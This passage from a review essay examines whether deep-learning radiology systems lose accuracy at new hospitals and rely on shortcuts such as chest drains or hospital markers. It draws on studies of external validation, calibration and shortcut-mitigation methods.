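| Brittleness | Researchers who look for shortcuts find them | Answers that stay the same when researchers add or remove a suspected mark, and accuracy that holds up on matched patients |
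| Missing compositional structure | Systems fail on rare combinations of familiar findings | Equal accuracy on rare and common combinations of the same findings |
| All three together | Systems need human review | A system that does as well alone as with a radiologist, including on unusual cases |

A fall in performance at a new hospital does not by itself prove Marcus right. Zech and colleagues found a significant fall in three of five comparisons, but the hospitals also differed in how readily they labelled a film as pneumonia. Some hospitals have patients whose scans are harder for anyone to read. The fairest test would have radiologists read the same films, to see whether the network's accuracy falls more than theirs. Tests on rare combinations of findings need the same comparison, because these may be difficult for people too.

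The prediction about shortcuts is difficult to refute, because researchers who find none can always suspect one they have not thought of. Researchers can test it fairly if they name the suspected features in advance and say how large an effect would matter. For example, an ink mark that moves a score from 2% to 3% is harmless if the threshold for a biopsy is 10%.

A system may need human review and still not benefit from it. Reviewers have to accept the system's correct answers and reject its mistakes, but Knowable Magazine reports that unconscious biases can lead doctors to rely on AI too much or to dismiss it wrongly. A trial therefore has to compare the radiologist alone, the system alone and the two together. Without the system-alone group, it could show that AI helps radiologists but not whether the radiologists' checks improve on the AI.

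## Tests at hospitals the system was not trained on

If Marcus is right about training distributions, a network should do worse at hospitals that supplied none of its training images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. This is the study in which a network learned to recognise Mount Sinai's departments.

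The researchers trained a standard convolutional network to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested each version on new patients from the same source, then on patients from elsewhere.

| Source of training films | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
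| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

All five external scores were lower than the internal scores, and three of the drops were statistically significant. The other two were for networks trained on one hospital's films and tested on Indiana's. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

The network trained on both hospitals had the largest fall, but its internal score was misleading. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. Its score on the combined films was higher because it could tell the hospitals apart. About 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from the NIH. If we pick one film with pneumonia and one without, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. Ranking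 films by hospital gets all of those pairs right, and guessing gets half of the pairs from a single hospital right. Together these give an AUC of about 0.86 without using any information from the lungs.

At Indiana, the same network had the highest score of the three, although the margins of error overlap. A hospital there would have had reason to choose it, even though its score dropped the most from the internal test. The size of the drop shows how much the internal test overstated performance, but a buyer also needs to know the external score itself.

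### Making pneumonia equally common

The hospitals differed in their patients, equipment and labels, and in how common pneumonia was. To isolate the effect of this last difference, Zech and colleagues assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every collection, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
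|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, knowing which hospital a film came from did not help to predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well at Indiana as on its internal test. Whenever pneumonia was more common at one hospital than the other, the internal score was higher and the Indiana score lower than with equal frequencies. The evidence for inflated internal scores is stronger than the evidence for worse performance at Indiana, again because Indiana had only 39 cases.

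This experiment supports Marcus's complaint that networks don't separate correlation from causation more than it supports the idea that they fail on any data unlike their training data. Indiana's films came from an unfamiliar hospital in all five versions, so unfamiliar images alone can't explain why performance fell so much in some of them. The difference came from a correlation between hospital and disease that was useful only at the training hospitals. The network whose performance held up at Indiana still wasn't especially good, with an AUC of about 0.73.

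### How often performance falls, and how far

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms. Seventy of the algorithms (81%) did at least slightly worse on external data. Forty-two (49%) lost at least 0.05 on a performance scale from 0 to 1, and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10. None of the study characteristics examined in the review explained the size of the loss.

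If a change of hospital made no difference, about half of the algorithms would do worse by chance, so the fact that 81% did worse is good evidence of a real effect. Some of the drop may come from selection, because developers tend to publish the version that scored best on their own data, and a best score usually includes some luck. Half of the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing at all, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse outside the training hospitals.

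An earlier review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found a similar range in research from 2015 to 2019. Across 77 studies that allowed a comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, and changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Large losses still occur. In *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model*, the mean AUC of a network that graded hip fractures fell from 0.958 on its internal test to 0.748 on an external one.

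*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reported a median AUC loss of about 0.03 and specificity losses of "up to 24%". The latter figure is a drop of 24 percentage points in one study of neck fractures, where specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients. The review covers only six studies, and specificity rose in two of them. It also states that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests, but only two of the four external sensitivities in its table are above 85% (86% and 95%). The other two are 74.3% and 83.4%. The same table lists a study of nasopharyngeal scans as detecting prostate cancer. Given these errors and the small number of studies, the review is a poor basis for a general rule.

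*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis of 44 studies, found the opposite pattern. Sensitivity was 94% on internal data and 85% on external data, while specificity was almost the same (91% and 92%). The internal and external figures come largely from different studies, so they don't compare the same systems across hospitals. Still, it seems that a network can lose either sensitivity or specificity at a new hospital, so the hospital can't assume that the errors will be false alarms.

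Models that don't use deep learning can also perform worse on external data. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reviewed models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Many were conventional statistical models, such as logistic regression. Across all the models, combined sensitivity was 77% internally and 73% externally, a difference within the margin of error. However, the external AUCs drifted downwards between 2019 and 2026, while the internal ones rose slightly.

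Most studies do not include an external test. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) examined 213 studies published since 2018. Only 18.8% validated their models externally, and none reported how much performance fell under added noise, lower resolution or a change of data source. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* found external validation in 11 of 40 studies. Marcus and Little's 2019 complaint about too little external testing was fair, and these reviews suggest that it still applies to much of the literature.

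The few studies that test externally may not be typical. The losses they report could look too small if developers are reluctant to publish embarrassing results, or too large if researchers who set out to expose a failure have little to publish when they find none. Yu and colleagues could not rule out publication bias. They also advised caution when external results are better than internal ones, because test images may have leaked into the training data or the external patients may be unrepresentative.

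### Ten COVID-19 models at two new hospitals

Researchers produced many networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often using poor public data and testing only on images from the same source. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) tested ten of the published designs more fairly in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*. They trained all ten on 20,515 X-rays from hospitals across the UK's National Health Service (NHS), excluding any from Leeds, then tested them on 824 held-out X-rays from the same database, 11,204 from Leeds and 852 from a hospital in Granada, Spain.

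The models did no worse overall at Leeds than on the held-out films, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.78 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. In Granada all ten did worse, with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.71. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the best model found 69% of the COVID-19 cases in the held-out films, 65% at Leeds and only 30% in Granada.

Harkness and colleagues concluded that the models generalised well nationally but poorly to other countries. One hospital in each country is not enough to show that, and the Granada test differed in other ways:

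- The creators of the Spanish collection had chosen its films by hand and cropped them, and all the films came from one type of scanner.
- A Spanish film counted as positive if the patient tested positive within 24 hours of the X-ray. In the UK data, the positive test could come up to 14 days before the X-ray or 28 days after it.
- Of the 426 positive Spanish films, 76 showed no visible sign of COVID-19, so a radiologist would have missed them too.

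Harkness and colleagues acknowledge that the labels differed. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a different or harder test, and the study can't show how much.

The mix of patients affected the results even within Leeds. Other kinds of pneumonia can look like COVID-19 on an X-ray. The best model's AUC was 0.78 on the full set of Leeds films and 0.88 on a smaller set that excluded patients with other pneumonias. That difference is larger than the drop in the same model's AUC between Leeds and Granada.

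Differences between the hospitals' patients also complicate Zech and colleagues' results. Most of Mount Sinai's films were portable X-rays of patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. Retrospective studies like these rely on whatever scans and labels the hospitals already have, so researchers usually cannot separate the effect of an unfamiliar scanner from the effects of sicker patients or looser labels.

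### A worse ranking or a misplaced threshold

A network can do worse at a new hospital because it ranks patients less accurately, which lowers its AUC. Or its scores may all shift up or down, which leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the old threshold flag too many or too few patients.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, show how large the second problem can be. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on NIH films and tested both at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, the convolutional network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, and its AUC for oedema (fluid in the lungs) was still above 0.82. But with the threshold chosen on NIH films, its sensitivity for oedema fell from 42% to under 1%, so it found only one of 121 cases.

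In Hanoi, the average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The Vietnamese labels were a consensus of five radiologists, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. A network can seem to improve at a new hospital only because the labels there are more accurate.

If only the frequency of the disease has changed, a formula corrects the probabilities. The odds of disease are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. If the disease has frequency π₁ in the training data and π₂ at the new hospital, then

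new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. If a well-calibrated network from Mount Sinai gives a film a 50% chance of pneumonia, the correct figure for the same film at the NIH is about 2.3%. This correction, like any rescaling, can't fix a worse ranking of films. Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai network ranked films less accurately at the NIH, where its AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717. It was also poorly calibrated there, with a calibration slope of 0.047 instead of the ideal 1.

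Hospitals can also reset the threshold using local scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a UK breast-screening programme that would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests at the vendor's threshold. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. After a software upgrade to the mammography machines, the rate roughly tripled, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version. External tests that keep the vendor's threshold may therefore make a system look worse than it would be after careful installation, but they are realistic for hospitals that install it without checking the threshold.

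Resetting a threshold requires enough local patients with the disease. Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set, aiming to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. Indiana had only 39 cases, so this meant catching 38 of them, and the true sensitivity could have been anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%. At that threshold, the network trained at Mount Sinai cleared only 9% of the Indiana films without pneumonia, compared with 43% at Mount Sinai. With so few cases, one or two difficult ones can have a large effect on the percentage cleared.

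Sensitivity and specificity together can help to distinguish a badly placed threshold from worse ranking of patients. Moving the threshold improves one measure at the expense of the other, so if both fall, the threshold can't be the whole explanation. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, trained a commercial Thai system, Inspectra CXR, on X-rays from one Bangkok hospital and tested it at 13 hospitals across Thailand. Mean AUC fell from 0.994 to 0.970, and mean sensitivity from 92.4% to 82.2%. The developers attributed the loss of sensitivity to the position of the threshold. But mean specificity also fell, from 98.6% to 95.9%, and both measures were lower for every one of the nine conditions, so the ranking must have become worse too. In pairs of one patient with a condition and one without, an AUC of 0.994 means that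 the system ranks the wrong patient higher in 6 of every 1,000 pairs, and an AUC of 0.970 means that it does so in 30.

The neck-fracture network behind the 24-point loss also ranked patients less accurately. Its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, according to figures in *SpineMAE*, while its sensitivity hardly changed. A new threshold could reduce its false alarms only by missing more fractures. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that networks moved between chest X-ray collections usually kept their sensitivity but lost specificity, and attributes this to miscalibration. Recalibrating those networks might recover much of the lost specificity, though their AUCs also fell somewhat.

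Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a statistical model could detect a network's errors at a new hospital without the correct labels. Developers often supply a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the network. The researchers combined the network's confidence with a measure of how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. Adding the heatmap measure barely improved error detection, and made it worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Confidence alone was more useful. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's positive findings were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the half in which it was most confident. Confidence was therefore still somewhat informative at the new hospital, but far too unreliable for a radiologist to skip the confident cases.

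### Products on the market

A commercial product may have been trained on more data than a research network, but hospitals often have little published evidence about it. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* identified 16 systems for analysing lung nodules that carried the CE mark required for sale in Europe. Six had no public peer-reviewed evidence.

Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested hChestXR, a CE-marked product, on 940 patients at three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian one. They left the threshold at the manufacturer's setting and checked the results against CT scans. The product found 91% of fractures and 90% of collapsed lungs, with a specificity of 98% for both. It found only 64% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung has lost air. More than half of its positive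 results for nodules, oedema, collapsed lungs and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were false. Specificity for consolidation ranged from 73% to 92% between hospitals.

The study has no results from the hospitals the product was trained on, so these figures can't show whether it did worse elsewhere. Basar and colleagues did not have the underlying scores, so they could not calculate an AUC or try other thresholds. All the patients had needed a CT scan, which probably made disease more common than among ordinary X-ray patients. With the same sensitivity and specificity, an even larger share of positive results would be false in a healthier group.

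Results for neck fractures show why one external test is not enough. *SpineMAE* lists two tests of software from the company Aidoc, which found 55% of patients with fractures in one and 76% in the other, with specificities of 94% and 97%. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* reports that a fracture application found a higher share, 90.3% of 155 patients with fractures, and cleared 91.9% of 173 without, on American and French scans from five manufacturers' machines. Software can therefore perform well on varied equipment, but the study did not compare it with radiologists reading the same scans under the same conditions.

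*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's system with radiologists on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. Over 39 months of follow-up, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care. They found a distribution shift, and the threshold needed recalibrating. A system that matches or beats radiologists on past images can still need adjustment before it is used on new ones.

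### Foundation models and training on many hospitals

A foundation model is a large network that is trained on a broad collection of images, often without diagnostic labels, and then adapted to particular tasks. Even with this broad training, a model can be sensitive to which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models for microscope images of tissue. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, and images that the model treats as similar get similar lists. In all the models except Virchow2, the hospital had more influence than the type of cancer on which images had the most similar lists. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure diagnostic errors, since a classifier built on one of these models could still learn to ignore the hospital.

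*Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* measured diagnostic performance on mammograms from four countries. Moving models to new populations lowered their AUCs by 0.2 to 0.3. With specificity held at 95%, sensitivity fell by 20 to 36 percentage points, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the loss. A foundation model's reported advantage could also reverse when ordinary networks received further training on the same data, so foundation models still need to be tested.

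More varied training data can improve ranking, which recalibration can't. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), networks that first learned from unlabelled X-rays at two hospitals gained about 0.095 in AUC at a third. In one of the studies Suleman and colleagues reviewed, adding artificial multiple sclerosis lesions to the training scans raised the external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* describes ultrasound models for ovarian tumours, trained on 17,119 images from 20 centres in eight countries. The models performed well across centres, scanners and patient ages, and outperformed both expert and non-expert examiners.

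These results are evidence that deep learning can work at a new hospital. But the problem that Zech and colleagues found when they pooled data from two hospitals could still occur, because a disease may be much more common at some of the training hospitals than at others.

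## Experiments that expose shortcuts and try to remove them

Vallée (2026) points out in *Toward universal representations of the living* that a network may do worse at a new hospital because of a shortcut, a different mix of patients or different labels. To show that a shortcut is responsible, researchers have to test for it directly. They can compare the network's results on images with and without the shortcut, edit it in or out of an image, or look for traces of it inside the network. Most of these experiments use chest X-rays.

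### Comparing films with and without the cue

Doctors insert a chest drain, a tube that lets out trapped air, to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A drain on a film is good evidence of a collapsed lung, but only because someone has already made the diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH films. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled the test films for drains and scored the two groups separately. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

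Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did much worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal. In that group, 60% of its positive results were correct, compared with 90% for films with drains.

A gap like this does not prove that the network uses the drain, because the collapsed lungs in one group may be easier to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found that a hip-fracture network had a sensitivity of 98% overall but 90% for subtle fractures. Subtle fractures are hard to see, which can explain the lower sensitivity without a shortcut.

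A more decisive test uses films in which the cue is misleading. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on films from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, chosen so that 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. The network's AUC was 0.995 on test films where drain and disease always went together, but 0.23 on films where every collapsed lung lacked a drain and every other patient had one. Difficult films alone would push the AUC towards 0.5. A score far below that means the network usually ranked a patient with a drain and no collapsed lung above a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain. The test set had only 100 films, but the effect is too large for that to matter much.

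These tests work only for cues that someone has thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering the films of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features. Only 17% of the films in the cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. On bone X-rays, though, the same method failed to separate films with metal implants from the rest. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that some failures depend on properties of the image signal that no hospital record contains.

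### Changing the image

Researchers who can edit a film don't have to worry about whether two groups of patients differ in other ways. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) edited films to study networks that detect COVID-19. Many published networks had been trained on positive films from one collection and negative films from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement with 408 positive films, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Their networks did very well on new films from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain.

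The researchers first ruled out some other explanations. The problem persisted with simpler networks, and with the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it. Heatmaps then suggested that the networks sometimes used the lungs but often used the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The edges of the image and the diaphragm also appeared to matter.

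To test the effect of the side markers, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative films. A marker in the style common among positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker in the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because technicians had positioned patients differently in the two collections.

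DeGrave and colleagues also trained image-generating networks to make negative films look positive and the reverse. The generators clouded or cleared the lungs, as real disease and recovery would, but they also changed the side markers and the borders. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed on the edited films. These edits altered many things at once, so the marker swaps are better evidence that a particular shortcut mattered.

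Some shortcuts also worked on data from new hospitals. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative films in both the original and the Spanish data, so some of the remaining performance may have come from position instead of disease. A good external score therefore does not prove that a network has learned to recognize the disease. In an Allen School (2021) article about the work, DeGrave said that doctors had probably made little or no use of such networks in patient care.

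Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, a tool that takes a real X-ray and a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass" and generates a version of the film with that finding added. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited films realistic, but they saw no real films for comparison, so that score may be too high. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the films that should have contained them, and the researchers dropped the other two.

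Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to normal films and ran four existing models on them. In every model, adding one finding changed the scores for all the others. The foundation model Ark+ showed the effect least, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of the increases may be correct, because the tool that added the findings often enlarged the heart too. But the larger heart doesn't explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the score for a hernia. The models seem to have learned that a patient with one abnormality is likely to have others, which is true of hospital patients in general but is weak evidence about any particular film.

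### Looking inside the network

A linear probe is a very simple classifier attached to one layer of a trained network. Researchers freeze the network's weights and train only the probe to predict the disease from that layer's activity. Comparing probes from different layers shows where in the network information about the disease becomes available. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text.

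The final probe detected collapsed lungs on NIH films with an AUC of 0.840 when there was a drain and 0.812 when there wasn't. This gap is far smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. But Pedersen and colleagues also sorted the films without a collapsed lung by drain, so each AUC apparently compares films that all have a drain or all lack one. The presence of a drain can't help a network rank films within either group, so a network could rely heavily on drains and still show only a small gap.

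Calibration can reveal a shortcut that ranking within a group hides. A network that relies on drains should score films with drains too high and films without them too low, at least when disease is equally common in both groups. Kina and Petersen found this pattern in a classifier built on another medical model, MedImageInsight. Pedersen and colleagues found that MedCLIP's probes were poorly calibrated and overconfident on films both with and without drains. This makes their probabilities unreliable, but it isn't clear evidence of a drain shortcut. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) gives more reason to suspect one, since all but one of the related models it tested did better on films with drains.

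The probes at different depths gave more ambiguous results. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, a small mark such as a red square affected a network's confidence in the later layers, while noise spread across the image affected it earlier. MedCLIP's confidence about collapsed lungs rose sharply in the later layers, as one would expect if it were using drains. But it also rose for films without drains, and real signs of disease may take many layers to recognise too. A comparison of two scanner makes was even less conclusive, because only four of the test set's films of collapsed lungs came from one of them.

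Some of the labels were also wrong. Software had labelled whether films without a collapsed lung showed a drain. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of these films and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". They also found an X-ray of a skull among the chest X-rays in PadChest, a large Spanish collection.

### Better data and edited films

In one study, assembling the training data more carefully to reduce shortcuts narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar sources but did not close it. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias. With COVID-19 films from Germany and pneumonia films from the NIH, its AUC was 1.00 on new films from those sources and 0.38 on films from elsewhere. When both kinds of film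 came from the same Spanish region and were prepared by the same research team, the AUC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones.

Matching the sources helped a great deal, although 0.63 is still poor. DeGrave and colleagues also found a large drop after training on films from this region. But these data were only partly matched, because the negative films came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years. A fairer test of good data would use both kinds of film from the same machines over the same months.

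Ben Ahmed and colleagues then trained their first network further on 160 films from new sources, which improved its accuracy on films from those sources. They acknowledged that it might not have learned to recognize the disease. All 80 new COVID-19 films came from Spain and all 80 new pneumonia films came from Stanford, so the network could have learned a new way to tell the sources apart.

Cooke and colleagues added counterfactual images to the training data. These are X-ray films edited by an image generator to show how they would look if the patient had a different condition. The resulting model's AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on real NIH films when tested on NIH films and on a Boston collection that the image generator had learned from. At other hospitals, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of six findings. Models trained on much larger collections of real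 films still did better on external data, so edited films seem most useful to developers who have little real data.

The edited films also caused a new problem. Each had exactly one added finding, and the retrained model tended to underpredict a finding when another was present. The earlier models had done the opposite, treating one abnormality as evidence for others.

This is some of the most direct evidence so far on Marcus's claim about compositional structure in scans. The model had a separate output for each finding, but the outputs shared most of the network, and the training films affected how the model read findings both individually and together. Cooke and colleagues describe the underprediction as slight, so it shows that the model is weak at combining findings, not generally unable to. They suggest generating films with several findings at once.

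### Rebalancing the films and separating the features

Other remedies change how the network learns from the films, not the films themselves. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several of these on the same data. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They chose the training films so that, in 95% of cases, diseased patients were of one sex and healthy patients of the other. One of their test sets reversed this pattern.

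The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which shows the network the rare kinds of film more often. Feature disentanglement instead splits the network's internal features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the shortcut, and penalises any statistical connection between them. The network then minimises

L = L_class + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where L_class is the usual error in predicting disease and sex, D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Müller and Berens tried several versions of D, including distance correlation and mutual information, which are both zero only when the two parts are independent. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to predict the patient's sex from the features and the network learns to make it fail.

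| Method | AUC on the standard test films | AUC with the pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 |

On these X-rays, the more complicated methods added almost nothing to rebalancing. The mutual information method also took 52 minutes to train, compared with two for rebalancing. The results differed for retinal scans to which Müller and Berens had added an artificial noise pattern. With the pattern reversed, rebalancing alone reached 0.90, and combining it with distance correlation reached 0.98.

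Networks with similar AUCs can also differ internally. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still identify a patient's sex from the disease features 67% of the time, compared with 54%, close to chance, after the combined method. The rebalanced network had mostly stopped using the patient's sex, but its disease features still contained information about it.

Kina and Petersen's remedy doesn't require retraining the image network. They rescaled its scores separately for films with and without drains, so that both groups were calibrated to the same frequency of disease. Suppose 75% of training patients with drains have a collapsed lung, and 25% of those without. The network gives a patient with a drain a 60% chance of a collapsed lung, and a patient without one 40%. Adjusting both groups to a disease frequency of 50%, using the formula for prevalence shift, would change these figures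 to 33% and 67%. The patient without a drain would then rank higher, a change that applying the same rescaling to both groups could not produce.

This correction raised the AUC on the reversed films from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network must have learned real signs of the disease that the drain had outweighed in the final score. However, the AUC on films where drain and disease went together fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The correction also requires a record of whether each new patient has a drain.

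The classifiers built on foundation models already performed better than the others before the correction. The one built on MedImageInsight had an AUC on reversed films of 0.64 before the correction and about 0.89 after it. Broad training seems to have reduced the reliance on drains without removing it.

### Corrections at one site and invariance across sites

A correction fitted to one hospital's data may not work at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including rebalancing and adversarial training. They studied age, sex and race as possible shortcuts and measured how much each network's error rate differed between groups. Networks given ordinary training missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage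 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

On new Boston films, several of the methods closed such gaps with little loss of AUC. Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on films from other hospitals, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five of them, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere, but for the combination of fluid around the lungs and age, the relationship was almost perfect. Overall AUC carried over well in every case, so the networks' accuracy transferred to other hospitals better than their fairness between groups.

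A change of hospital can affect groups differently. A network trained at Stanford to recognise normal films had about the same error rate for men and women there. In Boston, the rate at which it wrongly cleared sick patients was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men.

The networks that carried over best were those whose features contained the least information about the patient's group. Adversarial training, which removes that information, gave the smallest average gaps in error rates between groups. Its result in Müller and Berens's benchmark was mediocre, but that benchmark measured how well networks ranked patients after a reversal, not these gaps. Removing the information is also not always desirable. Yang and colleagues note, for example, that sex affects breast cancer risk.

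A more ambitious approach is to train on several hospitals and look for features that have the same relationship to the disease at all of them. Vallée writes this condition as

P(Y | Z, E) = P(Y | Z)

where Y is the outcome, Z the features and E the environment, such as a hospital. Once Z is known, learning which hospital a film came from should not change the probability of disease.

Some methods have a similar aim but work by removing any information about where a film came from. DeGrave and colleagues explain why this cannot work when all the positive films come from one source and all the negative ones from another. Source and disease are then perfectly correlated in the training data, so removing all information about the source also removes all information about the disease. Marcus's even numbers posed a similar problem, because two different rules fitted every example. Janizek told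 the Allen School that techniques that reduce weaker associations fail when the association is perfect.

Invariance also offers little protection against a shortcut that works everywhere. If patients with drains are about equally likely to have a collapsed lung at every hospital, the drain meets Vallée's condition and a network can keep using it.

### Building in anatomy and physiology

Marcus's preferred remedy is to give systems knowledge that they don't have to learn from examples. The simplest anatomical version is to give a network the location of the lungs. Ben Ahmed and colleagues had already done this by using software to crop every film to the area around the lungs, and their network still scored 0.38 on unfamiliar sources. Cropping removes most letters and arrows, but differences in exposure, contrast and patient position remain.

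*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a similar system by Bassi and Attux, which outlined the lungs before classifying the film. Its heatmaps matched areas that radiologists considered important, but its results were still biased by the collections it was trained on. A network can therefore rely on the wrong feature even within the right region. Another method trains a network to base its answer on regions that people have marked as diseased. Kina and Petersen report that their rescaling did better than this method on the same drain problem and didn't need the marked regions.

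Vallée proposes building physiology into the model instead. Blood pressure, blood flow and vessel resistance vary from person to person, but the same physical laws relate them at every hospital. Training could penalise a model whose internal features violate those laws. Vallée presents this as a hypothesis and says the evidence is strongest for continuous signals such as pulse waves. Few studies have compared the approach directly with simpler corrections. It is also less clear which equation would constrain a single X-ray, so these results do not settle whether the richer kind of knowledge Marcus has in mind would help.

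### Faulty data or faulty learning

Marcus blames shortcuts on learning from correlation itself, and he says more data will not fix the problem. If shortcuts come from faulty datasets instead, ordinary training should work once the data improve.

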